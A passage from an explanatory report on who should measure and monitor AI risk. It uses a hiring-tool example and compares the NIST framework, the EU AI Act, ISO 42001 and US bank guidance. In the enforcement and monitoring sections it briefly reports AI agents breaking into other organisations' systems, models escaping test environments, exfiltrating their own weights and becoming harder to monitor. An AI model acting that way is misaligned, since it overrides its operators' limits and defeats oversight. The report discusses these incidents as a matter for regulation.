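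| | 4.3: improvements or declines shown by field data and consultation | Employer, with the vendor |
| Both | 2.6: safety | All three |
| | 2.7: security and resilience | Developer and vendor |
| | 2.10: privacy | Developer for training data, vendor and employer for logs |

Outcome 2.6 clearly belongs to both stages, because it requires evidence that a system is safe before deployment and also covers real-time monitoring and response times for failures. Outcome 2.11 is the hardest to place. The vendor of a hiring tool can compare error rates before release, but the employer's selection rates depend on who applies, so 2.11 also requires measurement after release.

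NIST's MEASURE 2.11 states that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented", but it doesn't specify who evaluates them. GOVERN 2.1 addresses this by having an organisation document the roles and lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing risks and make them clear to its staff. This works well enough inside one company, but in the hiring example the measurements are spread over three companies.

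Some outcomes involve more than one company. Under MANAGE 3.2, a vendor that builds on a developer's pre-trained model has to monitor that model as part of its regular maintenance. Under MANAGE 1.4, an organisation documents the risks that remain for "downstream acquirers" and end users, so the developer should warn the vendor about any it hasn't fixed.

Even so, all three companies could follow the framework and leave a serious risk unmeasured. MEASURE 1.1 lets an organisation document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. The vendor and the employer could each truthfully record that it can't measure wrong rejections, and nobody would read a sample of rejected CVs to find them.

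NIST's companion playbook suggests actions for each outcome, some of which would help here. *Measure*, the playbook's chapter on this function, recommends that organisations compare performance before and after deployment and check how far a measurement made in one setting applies to another. A vendor can't make the before-and-after comparison without the employer's data, so following the advice would at least prompt the two to discuss sharing it.

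### Which people should do the measuring

NIST's *Appendix A* describes tasks by stage in a system's life. The testing tasks are:

1. During design, check the assumptions behind the system and its data against the intended use.
2. During development, validate and assess the model.
3. During deployment, validate the whole system as it goes into production, including how people experience it and whether it complies with the law.
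4. During operation, monitor and recalibrate the system, track incidents, look for unexpected effects and provide redress.

These stages fit the hiring example fairly well. The developer does the second, the vendor does most of the third, and the employer has to take part in the fourth. But NIST's list of people who may operate and monitor a system includes operators, designers, users, product developers, auditors, compliance experts, managers and researchers, which is too broad to determine whether the vendor or the employer is responsible for that work.

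According to the appendix, the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. NIST (2023) uses another ISO standard's definition of validation, which is confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. For example, one team might run 3,000 CVs through the hiring tool, and a second team, which has less reason to defend the test, might decide whether the results justify selling the tool to hospitals.

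MEASURE 1.3 applies the same idea to regular assessments, which should involve internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors". A company can therefore meet this outcome entirely with its own staff. The playbook suggests checking whether those staff have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether they have an incentive to find problems. A test team whose bonus depends on the launch date would fail that check, even if none of its members had written any of the product's code. NIST's references for this outcome include the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks, which have much longer experience of independent validation.

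The supplier of a system may also have a different tolerance for risk from the buyer, as Appendix A points out. If the supplier accepts up to 4 per cent wrong rejections and the employer buying the system accepts only 2, a result of 3 per cent meets the supplier's limit but not the employer's.

### Drafts and revisions

All of this comes from version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST is replacing. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. It keeps Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page that the agency updated in September 2026, uses the phrase for its general work on testing, guidelines and standards. The new name therefore doesn't mean that the framework now covers only systems cleverer than people.

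The revision is partly political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In version 1.0, the instruction most obviously affects GOVERN 3, which covers the diversity of the workforce and of decision-making teams. The instruction doesn't mention fairness testing, and a company that sells hiring software has reason to measure bias whatever NIST decides, because discrimination law still applies to its customers.

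The TEVV-Athlon, NIST's method for designing evaluations, is still a draft, and NIST took comments on the first public version from 7 August to 6 October 2026. In the draft, an organisation runs "Events" and uses "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what it wants to measure. For the hiring tool, one block might concern wrong rejections, and an event might be a silent trial on an employer's applications. NIST also asked for comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. If those are still open, two companies that both promise "validation" in a contract should spell out what they will do.

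NIST's *Outline* proposes a separate standard on the same subject and asks reviewers how it would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance on AI testing. None of these drafts is binding. A vendor writing a contract now would do better to name the tests than to cite a framework that is about to change.

### What the monitoring workshops found

NIST examined monitoring separately in NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. Rao and colleagues drafted a set of monitoring categories from an initial 23 papers, partly by having three language models sort the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 people at a meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. These add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of over 250. Participants criticised the draft categories, the literature review grew to 87 papers,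 and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

The result was six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply them to the hiring tool.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled rejections that recruiters disagree with |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Outages, and the time taken to score a CV |
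| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often recruiters open a CV before they reject it |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Share of CVs with hidden text |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Share of decisions with the records that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Whether many employers turn down the same people |

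Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, while a larger share of the papers dealt with security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. The difference may also reflect who attended. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers, 42 as deployers or distributors, 39 as outside evaluators and 24 as computing or hosting providers. Participants could choose more than one role, and the breakdown has no figure for model developers. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings. The workshops are therefore good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of how common each problem is.

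Participants did not agree on who should monitor. They also asked who is responsible for resolving incidents and, if someone finds a problem, "who can act on it?" The examples in the table suggest why they couldn't agree. The employer knows whether its recruiters open the CVs, the vendor knows about outages, and no single company can tell whether many employers are rejecting the same people.

In May 2026, NIST held another workshop, on incidents, with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

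### Developer, deployer or independent party

The argument for having the developer measure risk is based on access. The developer can read the model's activations, search the training data and repair the model. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus among researchers that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals. A developer that hosts its model can also watch for a new kind of misuse across thousands of products, while each vendor sees only a few cases.

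According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, developers don't know what requests are for unless a deployer monitors use or passes on what customers report. A request to rank ten CVs looks much the same whether the employer will interview all ten people or only the first. This is the main reason for assigning measurement to the deployer, which knows how it uses the answers and can see some of the consequences.

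Deployers can miss risks too. Workshop participants pointed out that staff may use AI services through personal accounts, even when their employer supplies an approved tool. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a personal chatbot account leaves no record in the employer's logs. Many deployers also lack the expertise to monitor AI well. One participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", which may be worse than knowingly having no monitoring.

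Testing is cheaper for whoever can pool data. In the earlier example, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 92 per cent took 383 labelled cases. At a made-up price of €10 per label, that test would cost €3,830. A hundred employers that each ran it would spend €383,000 in total, while the vendor could run it once on a sample from all of them. However, the pooled test would measure only average accuracy across employers. Suppose the tool's accuracy fell from 95 to 65 per cent at one employer and stayed the same at the other 99. If they all had the same number of applicants, average accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points, and the vendor would almost certainly miss it. The pooled test therefore can't replace local checks, though the vendor could use it to decide how many are necessary.

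Participants also said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers want to buy them. Monitoring may make the product slower, more expensive or less capable. Rao and colleagues cite research that calls this a "monitorability tax", which developers may have to accept to keep agents open to inspection.

Neither the developer nor the deployer has a strong incentive to look for harm to outsiders. Participants complained that AI companies face few requirements to consider such harm and have little reason to report incidents. In hiring, the person harmed is an applicant, who pays neither the vendor nor the employer. A vendor that finds a fault may lose a sale, and an employer that finds bias may create evidence for a lawsuit. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when so many compliance failures occur.

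An independent party has less reason to overlook problems, but it usually has less information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share without consent, and confidentiality agreements with business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. Outside evaluations are also often one-off events, as a participant noted, but detecting drift requires repeated measurement. Independence is a matter of degree. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, and an auditor that depends on a vendor for next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient.

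Independent parties are better placed to test models before or between releases. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. If the data stay private, contamination should be less of a problem than with public test sets. The grades still won't measure how a model performs on a particular employer's applicants.

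For a product like the hiring tool, the vendor is the most sensible choice for routine monitoring because it can see the model's inputs and outputs, compare customers, and change the product. The employer would have to supply outcomes and check a sample of its own decisions, and the developer would have to give notice of changes. An outsider should sometimes check the vendor's figures, since the vendor has an interest in them. This arrangement works only if customers can identify the vendor and hold it to a contract.

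### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can't see the requests, add a filter to the copies or take the copies back. One workshop participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

This undermines the case for making the developer monitor the model, because most of the developer's special access is gone. Whoever hosts the model can record its activations, build probes and log every request. The developer still has its knowledge of how it trained the model and, unless it has published it too, the training data. It could also collect reports from people who use the model, but research cited by Rao and colleagues found that reviewing downstream use takes continuing resources and that the information is harder to collect because open models are decentralised.

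Responsibility for monitoring therefore has to pass to whoever runs the model. That works reasonably well in hiring, because a vendor that builds its tool on an open model is identifiable and has customers and a contract. The vendor also takes on work that the developer of a hosted model would have done, such as screening for misuse.

The arrangement fails when the person running the model wants to do harm. Participants mentioned people who fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material, and said that many organisations don't monitor for this. Someone who runs such a model at home is its deployer, and won't file an incident report. Independent researchers can examine the weights without asking permission, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they rebuilt the hidden-objective model on Llama, but they can't see what happens on a stranger's computer.

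For harms of this kind, the developer's tests before publication are the last measurement that can prevent them. Those tests need to cover modified versions of the model too, because users can train away its refusals. A developer can estimate the risk better by fine-tuning its own model to comply with dangerous requests and measuring how much help it gives than by counting refusals. It should also set a stricter threshold than it would for a hosted model, because it can't correct a mistake the way OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

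### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work rather than how well any one product performs. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but a certified vendor could still sell a poor hiring tool, provided it had a proper process for detecting the tool's faults. NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

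Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how, and when. The organisation must also run internal audits with impartial auditors, much as MEASURE 1.3 recommends assessors from outside the development team. An annex adds more specific controls for verification and validation before release, performance monitoring in operation, and event logs, which the organisation must keep at least while the system is in use. The organisation may leave out a control if it records a justification.

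The standard is less specific than NIST's framework about what to measure, but it covers the division of work between companies more fully. Control A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities across the system's life cycle between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. NIST's GOVERN 2.1 concerns roles within one organisation, so a vendor could satisfy it without speaking to the employer, which would be much harder under A.10.2.

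However, the certified organisation itself allocates responsibility for measurement. A vendor could require customers to monitor outcomes in its terms of service, show the auditor that clause, and sell to employers that have never measured outcomes. Assigning responsibility is useful only if the party that accepts it has the data and staff to do the work. A certificate also doesn't settle an employer's legal duties. Rao and colleagues cite a study that found that the ISO standards it assessed differed from the EU's AI Act even in how they define an AI system.

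### A matrix borrowed from cloud security

Cloud computing companies have long had to divide work with their customers. Microsoft publishes a shared-responsibility matrix with parts of the system in rows and kinds of service in columns. Microsoft is always responsible for the physical data centre, and the customer is always responsible for its own data, devices and user accounts. Responsibility for the other parts depends on what the customer rents. For example, the customer has to secure the operating system on a bare virtual machine, while Microsoft secures it for finished software such as email.

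The same layout works for AI measurement if the columns show how the vendor obtains and supplies the model. In this version for the hiring tool, each cell names the party that can do the work.

| Task | Model reached through the developer's API | Open weights, hosted by the vendor | Open weights, hosted by the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | Developer | Developer | Developer |
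| Read activations during use | Developer | Vendor | Employer |
| Log requests and run filters | Developer and vendor | Vendor | Employer |
| Test the product with the employer's own text | Vendor and employer | Vendor and employer | Vendor and employer |
| Find out how the people hired turned out | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Stop using a faulty model | Developer, vendor or employer | Vendor or employer | Employer |
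| Compare rejections across rival vendors' tools | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

An employer that moves the tool onto its own machines, perhaps to protect applicants' privacy, also takes over most of the monitoring. The employer may not realise this until something goes wrong, because the tool looks the same to its recruiters.

In cloud security, a customer can secure its user accounts without knowing how Microsoft guards the building, so each party can usually complete its own rows of the matrix alone. Measurements of an AI system depend more on what other parties do. The bias that Karvonen and Marks found, for example, depended on both the developer's model and the employer's text. A matrix for AI therefore also has to state what each party must send to the others, such as notice of a new model version, the text of a careers page or monthly totals of interviews and hires.

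No contract between the three companies can fill the last row. A vendor can check whether its own customers keep rejecting the same people, but it has no access to a rival's decisions. An outside body could make the comparison only if it had the power to collect records from all of them.

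## How EU law divides measurement between provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act turns much of this division of work into law. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for selecting job applicants, so the recruitment vendor (the "provider") and the employer (the "deployer") will both have legal duties to measure risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

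### The provider's duties

*Article 9* of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The recruitment vendor must list the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as applicants hiding text in their CVs. It must then test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling it.

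This stops the vendor from picking its limit for wrong rejections after seeing the result. But the vendor still sets the limit and can decide in advance whether its estimate or the top of the confidence interval has to fall below that limit.

The vendor also decides whether it has passed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, notes that biometrics is currently the only listed use that can involve an outside assessor. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The vendor can redesign the screen if recruiters stop reading CVs once they have the scores, but it can do much less about a recruiter who ignores the scores and discriminates.

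Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor has to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The choice of metric matters. If 50 of 1,000 applicants deserve an interview, a tool that rejects everyone is 95 per cent accurate, because it is right about the other 950, but it finds none of the 50. The Act requires the "relevant" metrics, so an authority could object if the vendor declared only that figure, but the Act doesn't specify which metrics are relevant.

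*Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy. A vendor that knows its tool misreads scanned CVs would therefore have to disclose this. It must report the tool's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically, in enough detail for both the provider and the deployer to monitor it. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. A provider that logged every score but not the model version might believe it had complied, even though nobody could later trace a shift in scores to a model update.

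Once a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as the system exists. The provider must follow a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. Article 9 then requires the provider to check the results for risks it missed, so the law makes providers feed live data back into testing, as a careful provider would anyway.

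The provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority, generally within 15 days under *Article 73*. The limit is ten days after a death, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which involves harm to people in several countries. In hiring, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. The vendor would normally have 15 days to report it, but perhaps only two if the same bias had affected applicants across Europe.

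The vendor must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule may be hard to follow for a vendor that uses a model through an API, because the model's developer can retire the old version at any time.

### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of overseeing the tool, and monitor its operation on the basis of those instructions. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Those data could include the company description that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. A description can be relevant and still have that effect, so this check would probably not catch the problem.

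If the employer has reason to think normal use may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the authority.

The employer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which is short for hiring. Suppose the tool scores an applicant in January, she starts work in March, and her manager reviews her performance in September. The employer may have deleted the log by then, so nobody could compare the score with the outcome. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which could mean longer, but data protection law gives employers a reason to delete applicants' records early. When the vendor hosts the tool, the vendor may control the logs instead.

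Employers that use a high-risk system must tell applicants about it. This makes complaints more likely, since people who don't know that software ranked them are unlikely to report it.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), certain deployers must also complete a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they put a system into use and update it if relevant circumstances change, and the Commission is consulting on a template for it until 15 January 2027. A city council that bought the recruitment tool would have to do this assessment, but most private employers wouldn't.

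### Gaps between the two sets of duties

Suppose the vendor's instructions tell the employer to check for outages and count how often recruiters override the tool. An employer that does both has monitored the tool on the basis of the instructions, even if it never compares how many men and women get interviews. The vendor, which writes the instructions, has commercial reasons to keep the list of checks short. For example, including a bias check suggests to buyers that the tool may be biased.

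The vendor also depends on the employer for information. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither phrase clearly requires an employer to record how its new staff performed or to read a sample of rejected CVs.

A vendor that relies on customers to volunteer data could badly misjudge its tool's error rate. Suppose it has 100 customers of equal size, and the ten that send data are careful employers where the tool wrongly rejects 3 per cent of good applicants. If the rate at the other 90 is 8 per cent, the average across all customers is 7.5 per cent, but the vendor's monitoring would show 3 per cent.

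The rules on incidents have a similar weakness, because the reporting deadline starts only when the vendor or the employer becomes aware of the incident. An employer that never calculates selection rates by sex may never become aware of discrimination, and so has nothing to report. The employer is allowed to process the sensitive data needed to calculate rates by ethnic group, but is not required to calculate them.

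Public authorities can fill part of the gap. Under the amended Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents that the Act requires, and that authority can get them from the vendor or the employer. An equality body could in principle compare rival vendors' tools, which none of the companies can do. But it can't obtain measurements that neither the vendor nor the employer has made.

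### When an employer becomes the provider

*Article 25* transfers the provider's duties to a deployer, or to any other company, that does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer could do the last of these by accident. If its HR department sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the employer appears to become the provider of a recruitment system. It then has to do the testing, logging and monitoring a vendor would have done, and it probably has neither a test set nor anyone who knows how to build one.

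The 2026 amendment requires the chatbot's original provider to help the new provider by handing over enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough. This is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot to choose job applicants, but an employer that ignores the restriction will have a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

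The recruitment vendor is a provider from the start, because it sells the tool under its own name. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among the things supplied, and another change allows fines for breaking this duty. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It's hard to see how this will work for open-weight models, since a developer can't negotiate with everyone who downloads one.

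The definition of a substantial modification also needs clarifying. An employer that retrains the tool on its own hiring history is far more likely to have made such a modification than an employer that adds its careers page to the tool. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the value chain.

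### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended articles give the following dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
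| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The template was going to be compulsory, but the amendment made it voluntary so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. They will have as little as three months between the guidance and the first deadline.

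If a vendor lawfully sells its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to that tool only once its design changes significantly. One such sale also exempts later copies of the same type and model. Vendors therefore have a reason to release early and then leave the design alone, even if a newer model would make fewer mistakes. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

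### The most capable general-purpose models

The developer of the model inside the recruitment tool comes under separate rules. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and give certain information to the authorities or to companies that build on the models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

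The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with their obligations under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

The Code's chapter on safety and security commits developers to measuring risk both before and after release. Their evaluations must be at least state of the art and cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it may have. Suitable methods include question sets, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Developers also agree to run lighter evaluations at set points during development. They agree to bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model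 is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

After release, signatories must gather information that could show whether the risk is still acceptable. The Code suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving log analysis, and monitoring public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories that run their own products must monitor the model inside them. Signatories must also give some outside researchers free access to the model's most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, again except for models similar to safe ones. They normally update their risk reports to the AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

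The Code's deadlines for a first incident report resemble those for high-risk systems, but it adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights to an outside system. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance on incidents didn't address this parallel duty. The firm advises companies subject to both regimes to align their reporting where possible.

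Under the Code, the developer both tests and monitors the model, so the developer depends less on customers being willing to collect data. This arrangement suits the risks that the Code puts first: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer can test a model for dangerous knowledge without knowing which company will use it, but the vendor and the employer are still mostly responsible for measuring unfair rejections.

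### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information or model access, order a developer to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It says it prefers to start with technical discussions. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

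The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers.

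The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

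It is unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The doubt probably comes from the Act's exclusion of research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exclusion applies, a developer has to report a model that breaks into a hospital's computers after release, but perhaps not one that does so during a safety test. The Code is broader, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout development.

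In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They call on the EU to verify claims about things such as evaluation results, and to use all its powers. METR's reviews of Anthropic support the call for verification, and the Office can obtain by law the kind of unpublished material that METR saw only with Anthropic's agreement.

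In the hiring example, the AI Office supervises the model developer, while national authorities will supervise the vendor and the employer. If the vendor can't get the information it needs from the developer, it can complain through a channel the AI Office has opened for companies in its position. If the developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would generally supervise the tool as well, but national authorities would still supervise the developer's customers.

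### Objections to the high-risk rules

Critics call the Act's metrics vague, and its requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is vague. Recital 74 ties the level to a system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 15 only has the Commission "encourage" the development of benchmarks. The same rules cover hiring tools, exam scoring and medical devices, so a single accuracy threshold would be too strict for some and too lax for others. That is a good reason not to set a number, but a weaker reason not to name metrics. The Act could have required every provider of a hiring tool to publish the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects, without limiting that share.

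Technical standards should supply much of the missing detail, and a provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply. But the standards are late. The amending law cites this and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement, and says that applying the rules on the original date would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably. The postponement also disadvantages applicants, because employers can keep using these tools in the meantime. Vendors can count wrong rejections without a European standard.

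The Commission proposed making the start of the rules depend on the availability of standards and guidance. According to CERRE, lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and late standards can't postpone it automatically, but the rules may start before the standards are ready.

The weak flow of data from deployers is the hardest problem to solve with standards. The amendment strengthened the duty to pass information down to a new provider, but it did not change Article 26, which covers what deployers report back. One reason not to require more reporting is that small employers may lack the staff to track outcomes. Another is that applicants may not want their records sent to a software company. But a vendor that hosts its tool already has the CVs and the scores, and it can require customers by contract to send monthly totals of interviews and hires.

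The Commission's template could list those totals, and vendors could cite it in negotiations. But the template will be voluntary, and a vendor that insists on outcome data may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring all employers above a certain size to report a few totals would remove that disadvantage, and the requirement could exclude the sensitive records that the Act forbids them to share.

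## How bank and medical device regulators divide measurement

US bank supervisors expect a bank to check every model it relies on, even one it bought from another company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer. Regulators developed both approaches around models that perform a single task, such as predicting which borrowers will default.

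### Developers, validators and users in a bank

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models. It is usually known by the Federal Reserve's number for it, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divides the work among four groups:

- Developers test the model's accuracy, try extreme inputs and look for conditions in which it performs badly.
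- Validators, who generally neither built the model nor use it, examine the design and the developers' evidence, and run tests of their own.
- The business unit that uses the model is accountable for how it performs.
- Internal auditors check that the validators did their job properly.

The guidance calls the validators' role "effective challenge". Validators need to be able to find a model's faults, have no stake in the result, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed or restricted. Developers and users may do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks.

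An independent validator can correct errors that honest developers make. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a model on the same 500 cases and keep the one with the highest score. If every version is really 90 per cent accurate and their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 92.5 per cent on average, by luck. A validator who tests it on 500 fresh cases should expect it to score 90 per cent.

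Users notice faults too, but the 2011 guidance warns that they rarely question results that benefit them. A loan department with sales targets will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants, but perhaps not about one that approves too many.

After release, the bank reviews each model at least once a year and back-tests it by comparing its forecasts with what happened. If a model forecasts that 2 per cent of 5,000 new loans will default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults, and between 81 and 119 in 95 per cent of cases. If 130 loans defaulted, the bank would have to find out why. The range of 81 to 119 assumes that loans default independently, but a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so the real range is wider. A two-year forecast takes two years to check, so banks also need early warning signs, such as payments missed in the first few months.

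The bank also has to study overrides, where a loan officer goes against the model. If officers often overrule the model, or make better decisions when they do, the model probably needs revision. Overrides also provide some of the evidence about rejected applicants that an employer lacks, because the bank learns whether people the model rejected but an officer approved repaid their loans. But officers presumably approve the applicants who look safest, so the bank can't use those results to judge everyone else the model rejected.

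The 2011 guidance mainly addresses harm to the bank, such as financial losses, poor decisions and a damaged reputation. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses a little profit, but the borrower may be unable to buy a house. The validators are independent of the developers but still work for the bank.

### A model the bank cannot open

A bank that buys a credit model often can't see the code. Under the 2011 guidance, it still had to validate its own use of the model:

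1. Get the vendor's account of how it designed the model, its test results and the model's known limitations.
2. Find out what data the vendor used and whether they resemble the bank's own customers.
3. Change the inputs slightly and see whether the output changes by a reasonable amount.
4. Compare the model's output with another model or outside data.
5. Record and justify any customisation.
6. Monitor the model against the bank's own outcomes.
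7. Plan for the vendor to withdraw the model or go out of business.

The third and fourth steps partly make up for the missing code. If an extra $100 of annual income cuts an applicant's credit score by 60 points, something is wrong, whatever the code looks like. The comparison with another model is harder to interpret. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and two models trained on similar data may agree because they make the same mistake. The guidance warns banks not to take too much comfort from a close match.

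An employer could do much of this with a hiring tool, using edited CVs for the third step. But few employers have a validation team, or a regulator that might ask to see its work. The guidance also told banks to expect vendors to monitor their own products and share the results with clients. That gives banks a reason to ask for the kind of information a recruitment vendor might never volunteer.

### The 2026 replacement

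On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. They also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 OCC advice on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

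The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but is much less specific about how to do them.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | People with enough independence to be objective; the rigour of the review matters more than where they sit in the organisation |
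| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with attention to suitable controls |
| Overrides | Record and analyse them | No mention |
| Loss of a vendor's model | Have a contingency plan | No mention |

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

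There is a good case for flexibility, since a small bank with a few simple models may learn little from validating them every year. But validators often have to tell colleagues that a profitable model isn't ready, and a fixed annual review is harder to put off than one whose timing the bank chooses.

### Generative AI in banks

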